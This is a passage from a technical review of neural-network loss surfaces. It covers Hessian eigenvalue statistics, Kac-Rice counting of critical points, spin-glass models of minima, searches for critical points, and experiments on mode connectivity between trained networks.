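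Minima are much rarer than saddles below the threshold. Fyodorov's 2013 lecture notes give an exponent for the number of minima alone, (m − 1) − ½(m − 1)² − ln m. Subtracting it from Σ leaves (1 − m)², so the share of critical points that are minima shrinks like e^(−N(1−m)²) as N grows. Fyodorov and Williams had already shown that, for a general class of smooth confining functions, minima become exponentially numerous at the same threshold as critical points overall.

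These are averages over many random surfaces, so a few surfaces with enormous numbers of critical points could dominate them. Fyodorov and Williams would prefer to calculate the number for a typical surface, but regard this as hardly feasible. They are somewhat reassured that a separate method from statistical physics puts the transition at the same value of μ. The result above the threshold doesn't have this weakness, because every such surface has at least one minimum, so an average of one means that nearly all of them have exactly one.

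The spectrum's position relative to zero also distinguishes surfaces on the same side of the threshold. Fyodorov and Le Doussal (2018), in *Hessian spectrum at the global minimum of high-dimensional random landscapes*, found that the spectrum at the global minimum is a semicircle for all of these surfaces, with a width that depends only on f″(0). Below the threshold, its lower edge depends on how V behaves over long distances. If the correlations of V die out quickly, the edge stays above zero. If V varies ever more widely with distance, the edge sits exactly at zero, which gives very flat directions, and the surface has valleys within valleys. For the quickly decaying covariance f(q) = e^(−q), the threshold is 1, and the lower edge is about 0.009 at μ = 1.1 and about 0.0000007 at μ = 0.9. In this model the Hessian reveals something about the whole surface only through the spectrum's distance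 from zero, which spacing statistics discard.

### Different densities from simulated Hessians

The 2021 paper that reported GOE gaps in networks also illustrates how little those gaps determine. Baskerville and colleagues treated the loss as a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of points are jointly Gaussian. A kernel, like Fyodorov's f, sets the covariance between points. In their formula, the distribution of the Hessian depends on the kernel only through k′(0) and k″(0). They fixed k′(0) at 1, varied k″(0), and drew 100 Hessians of size 300 for each value. In some versions they added 100 exactly flat directions or 20 outliers to mimic real networks.

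The eigenvalue densities agreed to varying degrees with the semicircle, the density of the Gaussian orthogonal ensemble (GOE), but the histograms of gap ratios were indistinguishable from one another and matched the GOE. Baskerville and colleagues conclude that a model of a network's loss surface should assume GOE gaps but ideally should not assume a GOE density.

The advice is sound, but the simulation supports it less directly than it appears to. For a Gaussian process of this kind, the covariance between Hessian entries has three terms with the same coefficient, as in Fyodorov's calculation. The 2021 formula gives one of them a different coefficient, k′(0)². That term adds a random multiple of the identity to each Hessian, which shifts the whole spectrum but leaves the gaps unchanged, so GOE gaps were guaranteed in the basic versions. Pooling 100 semicircles in different positions can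 produce a histogram that is no longer a semicircle. With the correct coefficient, the shifts would be tiny compared with the width of the semicircle, and every kernel of this kind would give nearly the same shape.

The simulation also draws Hessians at single points without building a surface, so it cannot show how many minima any of these kernels would produce. Fyodorov's calculation connects the kernel to the number of minima. In a complementary example, stretching the axes of weight space changes the eigenvalue density but not the global structure. It can make a semicircular spectrum lopsided or give it a peak near zero, but it does not create or remove critical points or change their indices.

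### A valley in one piece or two

The connections between minima are another global property that the gaps do not fix. In the two-weight network f(x) = abx, a barrier separates the two branches of the zero-loss valley ab = 1, and a second hidden unit joins them. A change of coordinates shows why. With p = (a + b)/2 and q = (a − b)/2, the product ab equals p² − q², so the valley is the set of points where

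p² = 1 + q²

For each q there are two solutions, one positive and one negative, and no point with p = 0 lies in the valley.

A second unit with weights c and d adds two more coordinates, r = (c + d)/2 and s = (c − d)/2, and the condition for zero loss becomes

p² + r² = 1 + q² + s²

For each q and s, the solutions now form a circle in the plane of p and r instead of two separate points. A path can follow the circle from positive p to negative p without leaving the valley floor.

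At (1, 1, 0, 0), and at every other minimum with c = d = 0 on either branch, the two-unit network has the same Hessian as the one-unit network with two extra weights that have no effect on its output. Both Hessians have one non-zero eigenvalue, a² + b², and three zeros. A researcher who computed Hessians only at these minima could not tell which network had the barrier.

The difference appears away from the minima. At the origin, the two-unit network has eigenvalues −1, −1, 1 and 1, and the other has −1, 0, 0 and 1. The added unit gives the saddle a second direction of descent. Curvature at well-chosen points elsewhere can therefore reveal more than curvature at trained solutions, but choosing those points requires already knowing something about the surface.

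### Does the gap law make training irreducible?

Baskerville and colleagues also suggested in 2021 that GOE gaps indicate that the training dynamics of neural networks cannot be reduced to a simpler, smaller set of equations. They argued by analogy with quantum physics, where systems whose classical counterparts are chaotic tend to have the gaps of random matrices, while those with exactly solvable counterparts have the Poisson gaps of independent levels.

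Linear regression is a counterexample to the idea that GOE gaps rule out a reduced description of training. Its loss is exactly quadratic, so the Hessian is the same everywhere, and for centred inputs it is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Levi and Oz found GOE gaps in the covariances between MNIST pixels, so a linear regression on those images has a Hessian with GOE gaps. Yet its training under gradient descent with very small steps can be solved exactly. Along each eigenvector, the distance to the minimum shrinks like e^(−λt), independently of the other directions. The weights hardly move along directions with tiny eigenvalues. By t = 100, they have covered only 1% of the distance along a direction with eigenvalue 0.0001. Equations for the larger eigenvalues alone then describe nearly all the movement.

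The 2021 experiments include similar cases. Softmax regression has a convex loss, so it has no saddles or poor minima, and weight decay in training gives it exactly one minimum. Its eigenvalue gaps matched the GOE as closely as those of the deeper networks, including over whole datasets, where zero eigenvalues distort the measurement less. Untrained networks also had GOE gaps, as did the Gauss-Newton matrix of the network trained on bike rentals. That matrix is the Hessian of a linearised network, whose training problem is also solvable, but its result is weaker evidence because nearly all of its eigenvalues are zero.

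The analogy with quantum systems fails because the gap law there applies to the Hamiltonian, which governs how the system evolves at all times. A Hessian governs training only near one setting of the weights, and there the linearised equations separate into independent equations, as they do for linear regression. If training is irreducible, the cause must lie in how the Hessian changes as the weights move, and the gaps at one point contain no information about that.

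Poisson gaps would have been more informative, because they could mean that the Hessian splits into many parts that hardly interact, which researchers might be able to study separately. Similarly, the 2021 paper says that a breakdown of the GOE law in large networks would indicate some fundamental difference from small ones. Because the GOE law is so common, a network that follows it gives only weak evidence about that network in particular, but a clear departure would need an explanation.

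### What universality does allow

Universality is more useful for calculation. If a result depends only on properties that nearly all random matrices share, a theorist can derive it without knowing the Hessian's actual distribution, which is too complicated to write down.

The outlier formula that Baskerville and colleagues tested in 2022 is an example. They replaced an earlier version's reliance on the semicircle and on noise with no preferred directions with the weaker assumption of delocalised eigenvectors, and proved a general rule for adding matrices. If a random matrix X has such eigenvectors, and its spectrum converges reliably as the matrix grows, then the spectral density of X + D depends only on the separate densities of X and D. Adding two independent matrices whose semicircles have radius √2, for instance, gives a semicircle of radius 2, whether the entries are Gaussian or uniformly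 distributed. They found close agreement with the rule in simulated 500 × 500 matrices and in sums involving the connection matrices of random graphs.

Determinants are a second example. The threshold calculation above replaced the logarithm of |det| with N times the average of log|λ|. Theorists first justified that step for the GOE, and mathematicians have since proved it for a much wider class of random matrices. Baskerville and colleagues extended one of these theorems. Under the extended version's assumptions, critical points whose index is a vanishing share of N are no more numerous, on an exponential scale, than minima. This result about global structure does not require a GOE Hessian.

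The simplified formula still requires the average of log|λ|, which depends on the spectral density. Universality reduces the counting problem to finding this density but does not determine it.

Baskerville and colleagues sketch what the density of Hessian eigenvalues λ in real networks might imply. The tall peak near zero makes the average of log|λ| low, which would reduce the number of critical points. They expect critical points only where the slope of the true loss is small and the weights are not too large. They also expect the average to be negative, but its sign alone is not meaningful. Multiplying the loss by 100 raises the average by about 4.6 without moving any critical point, and a lower probability density of a zero gradient offsets the increase in the count. The peak therefore lowers the count only if the eigenvalues are small relative to the spread of the gradients. The argument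 assumes, without proof, that the counting formula and the simplified determinant apply to real networks, and that gradient noise grows with the size of the weights.

Their third application concerns optimisers that rescale the gradient by an estimate of curvature. Such a method replaces the weights w with

w − α(C + δI)⁻¹∇L

where α is the learning rate, C is the estimated curvature matrix and δ is a small constant called damping. Both C and ∇L are noisy, and they depend on each other in complicated ways. If C obeys a local law, the inverse is close to a fixed matrix when N is large. The noise in the update then comes from the gradient alone, and its average effect is easy to calculate. Random-matrix behaviour would in that case make training simpler to analyse, which sits awkwardly with the suggestion of 2021.

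Whether the replacement is valid depends on the damping δ, which engineers add to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero. The error in any one direction is at most roughly α|∇L|/(Nδ). For N = 10⁷ weights and δ = 0.001, that is a ten-thousandth of the length of an ordinary gradient step. With δ = 10⁻⁸, the usual default in Adam, the bound is ten times the length of that step, which is too large to be useful.

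A known theorem provides the local law for one family of Gaussian models in which the Hessian and the gradient depend on each other. Baskerville and colleagues think a proof for the Hessian of any deep network is still out of reach. They expect progress to come first for networks with independent random weights and simple activation functions, probably starting with the matrices of inner products between the networks' gradients.

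## Can random-surface models predict where the minima lie?

Fyodorov could count the critical points of his random surface because he had chosen its probability distribution. A neural network's loss surface comes from an architecture and a dataset, so anyone who wants to count its minima in the same way must assume a distribution for it. Several groups have done so since 2014, combining a counting formula that holds for a wide range of smooth random surfaces with assumptions about networks that are much harder to defend.

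### The Kac-Rice formula

Fyodorov's counting formula goes back to Mark Kac and Stephen Rice, who developed it in the 1940s. It gives the average number of critical points in a region of weight space without locating any of them. With many weights, the reasoning goes cell by cell:

1. Divide the region into tiny cells of volume dw.
2. Inside a cell the gradient is almost linear, so a step δ changes it by Hδ. The cell contains a critical point if some δ within it satisfies Hδ = −g, where g is the gradient at the cell's centre.
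3. As δ ranges over the cell, Hδ covers a region of volume |det H| dw, because the determinant is the factor by which a matrix multiplies volumes.
4. The cell therefore contains a critical point if −g falls in that region. The probability is p(0)·|det H| dw, where p(0) is the probability density of a zero gradient at w, and |det H| is averaged over the Hessians that occur when the gradient is zero.
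5. Adding up the cells gives the total:

expected number = ∫ p_w(0) · average of |det H(w)| dw

To count only minima below a given loss, a theorist sets |det H| to zero in the average whenever the Hessian H has a negative eigenvalue or the loss is above that value. The count then predicts the losses at which minima lie.

An example with one weight illustrates both factors. Let L(x) = tx + a cos x + b sin x, where t is a fixed slope and a and b are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The derivative at any x is Gaussian with mean t and variance 1, so its density at zero is e^(−t²/2)/√(2π). The second derivative is an independent Gaussian whose average absolute value is √(2/π). Multiplying the two and integrating over one period of length 2π gives 2e^(−t²/2) critical points on average. With t = 0 the average is 2, and every draw has exactly 2 because a wave has one peak and one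 trough per period. With t = 3 the average is 0.02, because only about one wave in 90 is tall enough to create a dip on a slope that steep.

The formula is attractive for neural networks because it needs only the joint distribution of the loss, gradient and Hessian at single points. Small networks had a reputation in the 1980s and 1990s for unreliable training, whereas repeated runs of large ones gave similar results. A crude model might be enough to explain both observations if high dimension by itself pushes minima towards similar losses.

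### From a ReLU network to a spin glass

In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) derived a random-surface model from a fully connected ReLU network with one output. They wrote the output as a sum over all paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes its input multiplied by the weights along it if every ReLU unit on the path is active. In a network with H layers of weights, each term therefore contains a product of H weights.

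This resembles the energy of a spin glass, a physicist's model of a magnet whose atoms influence one another with random strengths. In the spherical version, the energy is

L(w) = Λ^(−(H−1)/2) Σ X_{i₁…i_H} w_{i₁} ⋯ w_{i_H}

The sum runs over all ordered choices of H variables out of Λ, each X is an independent Gaussian, and the squares of the variables add up to Λ. Turning the network's loss into this formula takes six assumptions:

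- Each path has its own independent Gaussian input, although in a real network one pixel feeds a great many paths.
- Every path is active with the same probability, whatever the input.
- A network with only Λ distinct weights classifies almost as well as the original. Λ is the H-th root of the number of paths.
- Those distinct weights occur about equally often in every position in the network.
- The sum of the squared weights is fixed.
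- The loss is the absolute error or the hinge loss (a loss for two-class problems that is zero for confidently correct answers), and the switch between its two linear pieces is random and independent of the output.

The third assumption is drastic. A network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and one output has 88,500 weights and 7.84 million paths. The matching spin glass has about 199 variables, the cube root of the number of paths. Choromanska and colleagues cite evidence that up to 95% of a network's weights are redundant. They also trained a network on part of the MNIST data with each weight limited to three values, and lost less than 2.5% in accuracy.

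The assumptions also remove the labels. Under the hinge loss, the random output is symmetric about zero, so multiplying it by a label of +1 or −1 does not change its distribution. Under the absolute loss, the label affects only an additive constant. The model therefore has the same minima whether the labels are correct or random, and cannot represent what makes a task learnable.

### Why the minima form a band

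Antonio Auffinger, Gérard Ben Arous and Jiří Černý had already worked out the critical points of this spin glass. Their result follows from how the Hessian depends on the loss. At a point with loss Λu, the Hessian is a GOE matrix plus a multiple of the identity that grows as u falls. In suitable units, its eigenvalues fill a semicircle from −u − E∞ to −u + E∞, where

E∞ = 2√((H − 1)/H)

At the average loss, u = 0, half the eigenvalues are negative. The share falls to about 20% halfway down to −E∞ and about 2% at 90% of the way. At u = −E∞ the lower edge of the semicircle reaches zero. Critical points above this threshold are almost all saddles with many downward directions, and gradient descent can leave them.

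Minima and low-index saddles lie in a band between the global minimum, at u = −E₀, and the threshold. The lowest part of the band contains only minima, the next part also contains saddles of index 1, and so on upwards. For H = 3, the minima-only part runs from −1.657 to −1.653, and the threshold is at −1.633. The number of minima below a given level grows exponentially with Λ and increases towards the threshold, so nearly all minima are close to the top of the band. Choromanska and colleagues conclude that training a large network is very unlikely to end at a poor minimum, but that finding the global minimum takes exponentially long because the barriers between minima grow in proportion to Λ.

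How narrow the band is depends on depth. Solving their formula for the level at which the expected number of minima stops growing exponentially gives these values:

| Layers of weights H | Threshold | Global minimum | Height of the band, relative to the global minimum's depth below the average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.633 | −1.657 | 1.5% |
| 5 | −1.789 | −1.888 | 5% |
| 10 | −1.897 | −2.135 | 11% |
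| 20 | −1.949 | −2.341 | 17% |

In a three-layer spin glass, almost any minimum is nearly as good as the global minimum, but in a 20-layer one, typical minima are noticeably worse, and making the network wider does not close the gap. Even within the model, then, the claim that all minima are about equally good holds best for shallow networks.

Choromanska and colleagues tested the prediction by training 1,000 networks with one hidden layer of 25 to 500 units on MNIST digits shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. They also ran gradient descent on simulated spin glasses with 25 to 500 variables. In both cases the final losses varied less as size increased. The correlation between training and test loss fell from 0.76 for the smallest networks to 0.41 for the largest. They take this drop as a sign that searching for the global minimum is of little use.

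The comparison is loose because a network with one hidden layer has H = 2, which makes the spin glass a quadratic function on a sphere. Its critical points are the eigenvectors of a matrix. Only two are minima, the eigenvector with the lowest eigenvalue and its opposite, and both are global. The model therefore predicts that all 1,000 runs end at the same loss, whatever the network's size. The small networks ended at varied losses, which contradicts this prediction. The losses varied less in larger networks, but this has other possible explanations, such as a surface without poor minima.

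### Changing the network and the matrices

If the spin-glass model describes neural networks in general, its conclusions should not depend on details such as ReLU. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) extended the spin-glass link to residual networks. Their skip connections create paths of different lengths, so the corresponding spin glass mixes products of different numbers of weights.

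*The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (Baskerville, Keating and colleagues, 2020) approximates an arbitrary activation function by straight pieces of the form αx + β. The constants β act like extra inputs at the hidden units and add a fixed polynomial in the weights to the spin glass. This polynomial shrinks relative to the random part as the network grows, so the number of critical points grows at the same exponential rate as for ReLU, and the activation function changes only a smaller factor in front of the exponential. The bands of loss values are also slightly less distinct, since the lowest may contain saddles of index 1 and 2 as well as minima.

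They take this as evidence both for and against the spin-glass model. The result of Choromanska and colleagues does not depend on ReLU, but the model is insensitive to the choice of activation function, which strongly affects training in practice.

They also tested the assumption that paths are active at random. If this held for ReLU networks, each unit would be active on about the same share of inputs, and each input would activate about the same share of units. They measured both shares in perceptrons and small convolutional networks, before and after training. The share of active units varied little from input to input, except when a perceptron trained on MNIST received random noise. The share of inputs that activated a unit varied widely between units in almost every case. The clearest exception was an untrained perceptron on random inputs, the case furthest from practical use. They call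 this assumption the weakest link in the derivation.

In 2017, Jeffrey Pennington and Yasaman Bahri directly modelled the two parts of the Hessian at a critical point for networks with one hidden layer. They gave the Gauss-Newton matrix G a Marchenko-Pastur density and the residual term R a semicircle density whose width grows with the loss. They assumed that these two densities alone determine the density of the sum G + R. In this model, G dominates at low loss and there are no negative eigenvalues. Above a threshold loss, the lower edge of the spectrum falls below zero, and the share of negative eigenvalues grows like the 3/2 power of the loss above that threshold.

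Near the edge of the spectrum, the density of eigenvalues grows like the square root of the distance from the edge, so the fraction below zero grows like the 3/2 power of the distance between the edge and zero. The spin glass has the same exponent near its threshold, so finding it in an experiment would not favour either model. Pennington and Bahri's calculation describes the curvature of a critical point at a given loss, but not how many critical points have that loss. Counting them would take the Kac-Rice formula and a distribution for the gradient.

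### Did the early searches find critical points?

Dauphin and colleagues provided the first experimental support in 2014, when they found that the share of negative eigenvalues rose with the error at what they took to be critical points of small networks. Pennington and Bahri compared their theory with points that their numerical search had identified as critical. In *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses* (2020), Frye, Simon and colleagues argue that many of the points in both studies were probably not critical.

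Gradient descent won't settle at a saddle, so the searches often minimise ½|∇L|² instead. This is half the squared length of the gradient, and it is zero only at critical points. Its own gradient is H∇L, which is zero at critical points but also wherever a nonzero ∇L lies in the null space of H. Frye and colleagues call these non-critical points gradient-flat.

The problem can arise even with one variable. The function x⁴/4 − 3x² + 9x has a single critical point, at x = −3, but its slope has a local minimum of about 3.3 at x = √2, where the curvature is zero. A search that minimizes the size of the slope, starting at x = 2, moves to √2 and stops there, although √2 is not a critical point.

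Frye and colleagues used a more refined Newton method to run 100 searches for critical points in the loss of a small network that learned to reproduce 4 × 4 pixel versions of MNIST digits. They accepted a point as critical if the squared length of the gradient was below 10⁻¹⁰.

| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Probably a critical point | 14% |
| Gradient-flat, but not critical | 28% |
| Neither | 58% |

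In 89 of the 100 runs, the search passed through at least one strongly gradient-flat point. The method's results also depend heavily on the cutoff. On a linear network, whose critical points are known exactly, the method gave the correct relation between loss and index with the strict cutoff, but a badly wrong one with a cutoff of 10⁻². Pennington and Bahri used 10⁻⁶, which lies in the middle of the values at which searches on the nonlinear network got stuck. The 2014 paper gives no cutoff.

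The points that Frye and colleagues rejected showed the same pattern as the earlier studies, with few negative eigenvalues at low loss and many at high loss. The points that passed their test instead all had the same loss as a network with every weight set to zero, and a low but non-zero index.

The spin glass helps to explain how non-critical points could produce the expected pattern. In that model the gradient at a point is independent of the loss and the Hessian there, so loss and index are related in the same way at critical and non-critical points. Something similar may hold in real networks, since larger errors strengthen the residual term R everywhere. If so, the early plots show how curvature varies with loss, which is consistent with random-surface models, but they are not evidence that bad minima are rare.

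Frye and colleagues don't claim to have refuted that conclusion. Their networks were tiny, and training may avoid bad minima even where they exist. They did find one bad minimum, in a network trained on 50 images with random labels, and they cite a 2019 proof that suboptimal minima exist for almost all over-parametrised networks.

### Smooth regions and rough regions

By 2022 Baskerville and colleagues had dropped the spin glass. They instead wrote the loss on a batch of b examples as

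L(w) = L_true(w) + s(b) V(w)

where L_true is the average over the whole data distribution, V is random noise, and s(b) shrinks as the batch grows. A critical point of L is a place where the noise exactly cancels the slope of L_true. Far from the critical points of L_true, a large slope makes such a cancellation improbable, so the surface is smooth and has no critical points. Close to them, the noise may create exponentially many, and the surface may be rough.

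The one-weight example already behaves this way, with the slope t as L_true and the wave as the noise. If the wave has amplitude s, the expected number of critical points per period is 2e^(−t²/2s²). With t = 1, reducing s from 1 to 0.3 lowers this number from 1.2 to 0.008. With t = 0, it is 2 for any s > 0.

Baskerville and colleagues add that the noise grows with the size of the weights, which spreads out the distribution of the noise's gradient and makes an exact cancellation less likely. They conclude that the surface may have no critical points far from the origin.

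Besides the growth of the noise, the argument assumes without proof that the Kac-Rice formula and the simplified determinant apply to real networks, and that the most likely value of the noise gradient is zero at every setting of the weights. It also relies on the average of log|λ| being negative, but changing the units of the loss can reverse that sign, so the sign alone doesn't establish anything.

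A quantity that does not depend on units has to combine the determinant with the density of a zero gradient. Suppose that L_true is flat over a ball around the origin, at whose edge the root-mean-square weight is ρ, and that the gradient noise is Gaussian with standard deviation τ in each direction. Then, for large N, the Kac-Rice formula gives

(1/N) log(expected number) ≈ average of log(|λ|ρ/τ) + ½

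The ratio |λ|ρ/τ compares how much the slope changes over a distance ρ with how much it varies because of noise. The count is exponentially large if the geometric mean of |λ| is above about 0.6τ/ρ, and exponentially small if it is below. The peak of eigenvalues near zero lowers the geometric mean, but the spectrum alone does not determine whether it falls below that threshold.

The claim about large weights has a similar gap. Baskerville and colleagues expect the noise in the Hessian to grow with the weights as well, which raises the determinant. Critical points disappear far from the origin only if the gradient's effect is stronger.

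The published formula also omits a factor of s(b)^(−N). On a surface that is pure noise, changing s(b) only rescales the loss, so it cannot change the number of critical points, but in the printed formula the number changes with s(b). With the factor restored, the formula still predicts that larger batches simplify the surface where the true loss slopes, but not where it is flat. The division into smooth and rough regions is still plausible as a qualitative picture, but it gives no loss values for the minima, so it is a weaker prediction than the spin-glass model's band of loss values.

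### How training differs from a glass

Spin-glass theory also describes how these systems move. After sudden cooling, a spin glass's energy falls quickly and then ever more slowly. The system also ages, meaning that it takes longer to move a given distance the more time has passed since the cooling. In the spherical spin glass, this slowing happens because more and more directions become nearly flat, not because the system has to cross barriers. The energy levels off at the threshold, and reaching the deeper minima would take exponentially long.

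In *Comparing Dynamics*, Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018) looked for the same behaviour in neural networks. They trained a very wide network with one hidden layer, a small fully connected network, a small convolutional network and an 18-layer residual network. At many points during training, they measured the loss and the average squared distance the weights had moved since earlier points.

All four networks had an early phase at high loss and then a slow decline with ageing, as in a glass. Their training loss then approached zero, its lowest possible value, whereas the spin glass stays stuck above its global minimum and goes on ageing. Once the loss was near zero, the networks stopped ageing and their weights drifted at a rate that depended mainly on the noise in the gradient. The drift matched the noise less closely in deeper residual networks, a discrepancy the researchers attribute to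 their rough estimate of the noise.

The very wide network also aged, although theory suggests that its loss surface has no significant barriers. Slow, glass-like training is therefore not evidence of a rugged surface.

With only ten hidden units, that network's loss on CIFAR-10 instead levelled off well above zero, and its weights moved much as a spin glass does. Baity-Jesi and colleagues conjecture a transition between an easy phase, in which the network has more weights than it needs and bad minima play no role, and a hard phase with a rough loss surface. If they are right, the spin glass describes networks too small for their task, which modern networks usually are not.

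### Objections, replies and a verdict

Random-surface models also have the wrong spectral densities. The spin glass's Hessian has a semicircular spectrum, whereas measured Hessians have spectra with a peak at zero and outliers. The 2022 paper invokes universality, which would let a theorist replace the semicircle with a realistic density. This would correct the determinant, but the calculation would still need a distribution for the gradient and a reason to trust the formula.

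Exactly flat directions are harder to fix. In the two-weight network f(x) = abx, the gradient is (eb, ea), where e is the error, so a times its first component always equals b times its second. At each point the gradient can only lie along one line, so it has no two-dimensional density to put into the formula. The minima form a continuous valley, so there is no finite number to count. The 2020 version of the formula excludes such cases by requiring a non-degenerate distribution. ReLU networks with ordinary losses have the same rescaling symmetry. The spin-glass model avoids this problem by replacing the network's weights with a smaller set that lacks the symmetry. Weight decay also removes the symmetry, but it changes the loss surface.

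We might learn little about training even from a correct count of critical points. Baskerville and colleagues noted in 2020 that the theorems describe averages over all critical points, while gradient descent runs for a limited time and visits very few of them. They cited evidence that these averages may not matter to gradient descent. They defended the approach by arguing that physicists have often learned a great deal from unrealistic models of complicated systems. That is a fair defence of the spin glass as a source of ideas, such as the link between loss and index, but it doesn't justify applying the predicted loss values to a particular network.

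In their statistical-physics review, Huang and Deng list redundant weights and independence between variables among the assumptions that remain unverified for practical architectures. The claim that poor minima become exponentially rare rests on both. The proven results they cite cover narrower cases. One shows that deep linear networks trained with squared error have no suboptimal minima, but it does not extend to cross-entropy. For large networks with more weights than they need, Huang and Deng favor wide, connected valleys over separate basins. The spin-glass model instead predicts barriers between minima that grow with the size of the network, which researchers can test by looking for low-loss paths between trained solutions.

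## What do direct tests of global structure find?

If the spin-glass model is right about barriers, two training runs started from different random weights should end in separate basins. To test this, researchers train the same architecture twice and compute the loss along a path between the two sets of trained weights. They then measure the path's barrier, usually defined as the highest loss along the path minus the average loss at its two ends.

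The loss barrier between two minima depends on the path between them. In the two-unit network f(x) = (ab + cd)x, the weights (a, b, c, d) = (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) both give zero loss. The straight line between them passes through (½, ½, ½, ½), where the output is ½ and the loss is 0.125. The curve (cos θ, cos θ, sin θ, sin θ) joins the same two points, and the loss is zero all along it. Exchanging the two hidden units makes the second setting identical to the first, which removes the barrier. Researchers run tests on large networks that correspond to the straight line, the curve and the exchange.

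| Test | What it computes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | the loss at evenly spaced mixtures of two trained networks | low-loss curves that go around a bump |
| Trained curve | the loss along a curve whose shape gradient descent adjusts | better curves, so its barrier is only an upper bound |
| Permutation | the loss on the line after reordering one network's hidden units | orderings the search did not try, and redundancies other than ordering |
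| Slice | the loss on a plane through a few chosen weight settings | everything outside the plane |

### Training a curve between two networks

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, look for a path by treating it as something to train. Their simplest smooth curve is a Bézier curve with one adjustable bend θ between the trained weights w₁ and w₂:

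φ(t) = (1 − t)² w₁ + 2t(1 − t) θ + t² w₂

The bend θ is a full set of weights, as large as the network itself. The algorithm keeps w₁ and w₂ fixed and adjusts θ:

1. Place θ halfway between w₁ and w₂.
2. Draw a random t between 0 and 1 and compute the weights φ(t).
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at φ(t) on a batch of training data.
4. Multiply the gradient by 2t(1 − t), the share that θ has in φ(t), and move θ a small step in the opposite direction.
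5. Repeat from step 2 until the average loss along the curve stops falling.
6. Evaluate the finished curve on a fine grid of points (121 in their experiments).

One pass through the data usually takes less than 50% longer than in ordinary training. In the small network above, a curve with its bend at (0.91, 0.91, 0.91, 0.91) keeps the loss below 0.0003 along its whole length, while the loss at the middle of the straight line is 0.125.

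Garipov and colleagues applied the method to pairs of image classifiers trained from different random weights. The table gives the highest value at the ends, along the straight line and along the Bézier curve.

| Network and dataset | Training loss: ends, line, curve | Test error: ends, line, curve |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.04, 2.57, 0.04 | 7.0%, 90%, 7.0% |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 0.015, 2.61, 0.022 | 5.7%, 80%, 6.2% |
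| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.035, 2.20, 0.038 | 4.6%, 67%, 4.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.14, 4.94, 0.14 | 29.9%, 99%, 31.2% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.08, 5.53, 0.10 | 24.4%, 99%, 26.1% |

Guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3, so the worst networks on the straight lines were about as bad as guessing. On the curves the loss barely rose. A recurrent network that predicts the next word behaved similarly. Its test perplexity (lower is better) was 79 at the ends, 616 on the line and 84 on the curve.

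Rescaling the weights on either side of a ReLU unit can create flat curves along which the network computes the same function. Garipov and colleagues ruled this out for their curves by averaging the predictions of the network at one end with those of a network further along. Once the second network was about 40% of the way along the curve, the averaged predictions were as accurate as those of two independently trained networks, so the networks on the curve make different predictions.

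The method minimises the average loss, so it can miss a short spike, which adds little to the average. The grid of 121 points guards against this for the training loss, but the test error can rise even when the training error doesn't. For the Wide ResNet, a path of two straight segments had zero training error throughout, but its test error reached 10.4% at the worst point.

### Stretching a chain of networks

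Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, independently found similar paths with a method that chemists use to study reactions. The method starts with a chain of intermediate networks on the straight line between two trained networks. Each intermediate network moves downhill, but only at right angles to the chain, so that it cannot slide towards one of the ends. The algorithm spaces the networks out again after every step and inserts new ones wherever the loss between neighbours is unexpectedly high.

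The chain can settle on a path that is not the best one, so the highest loss on it is an upper bound on the barrier, which is the lowest maximum loss of any path between the two networks. If one path leads from A to B and another from B to C, joining them gives a path from A to C whose highest loss is the higher of their two maxima. With ten trained networks per architecture, nine paths that connect them all are therefore enough to bound the barrier for all 45 pairs.

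On CIFAR-10, the deep networks' training loss peaked at 0.003 to 0.03 along the paths, compared with 2.3 for an untrained network. The paths are less flat relative to the loss at the minima. For a 56-layer ResNet, the peak was six and a half times that loss on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 the loss rose from 0.04 to 0.30. Between halfway and four-fifths of the way through training, the training loss first falls below the peak loss on the paths. Test error along the paths rose by at most 0.5 percentage points for the deep networks on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on CIFAR-100.

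The barriers shrank as networks became wider and, especially, deeper, the opposite of the spin-glass prediction. Draxler and colleagues attribute this to spare capacity, using the example of a network with two hidden units that computes XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). Exchanging the two units gives a second minimum, and every path between the two minima misclassifies at least one input. Adding a third unit removes the barrier because it can replace each of the other two while they are exchanged. Adding a second unit to the two-weight network f(x) = abx removes its barrier for the same reason.

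If the loss is constant along a smooth path that leaves a minimum in direction v, then the Hessian H at that minimum satisfies vᵀHv = 0, so the loss has zero curvature along v. Minima connected by such a path must therefore have flat directions, although a flat direction need not lead to another minimum.

Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) went beyond single paths in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, finding multi-dimensional regions of low loss that join many independently trained networks. *Essential barrier height and a probabilistic approach in characterizing potential landscape* (2023) estimates barrier height without needing a path. It runs pairs of noisy processes on the surface and records how long each pair takes to meet. When barriers are higher, the share of pairs that have not yet met falls more slowly. By this estimate too, large networks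 generally have lower barriers than small ones.

### Straight lines after a shared start

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, asked when in training the final region becomes fixed. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each with its own random order of examples and random distortions of the images. They measured the error at 30 points on the straight line between the trained copies, and called them linearly connected if the error rose by less than two percentage points. They averaged the results over nine combinations of starting weights and data orders.

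With k = 0, the copies start from identical weights, but only a small network for MNIST digits passed the test. For all the larger networks, the error on the line rose to the level of random guessing. With a larger k, every network became linearly connected in test error.

| Network | Dataset | Point at which copies become linearly connected |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 (1.5% of training) |
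| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 (3%) |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 (16%) |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 (20%) |

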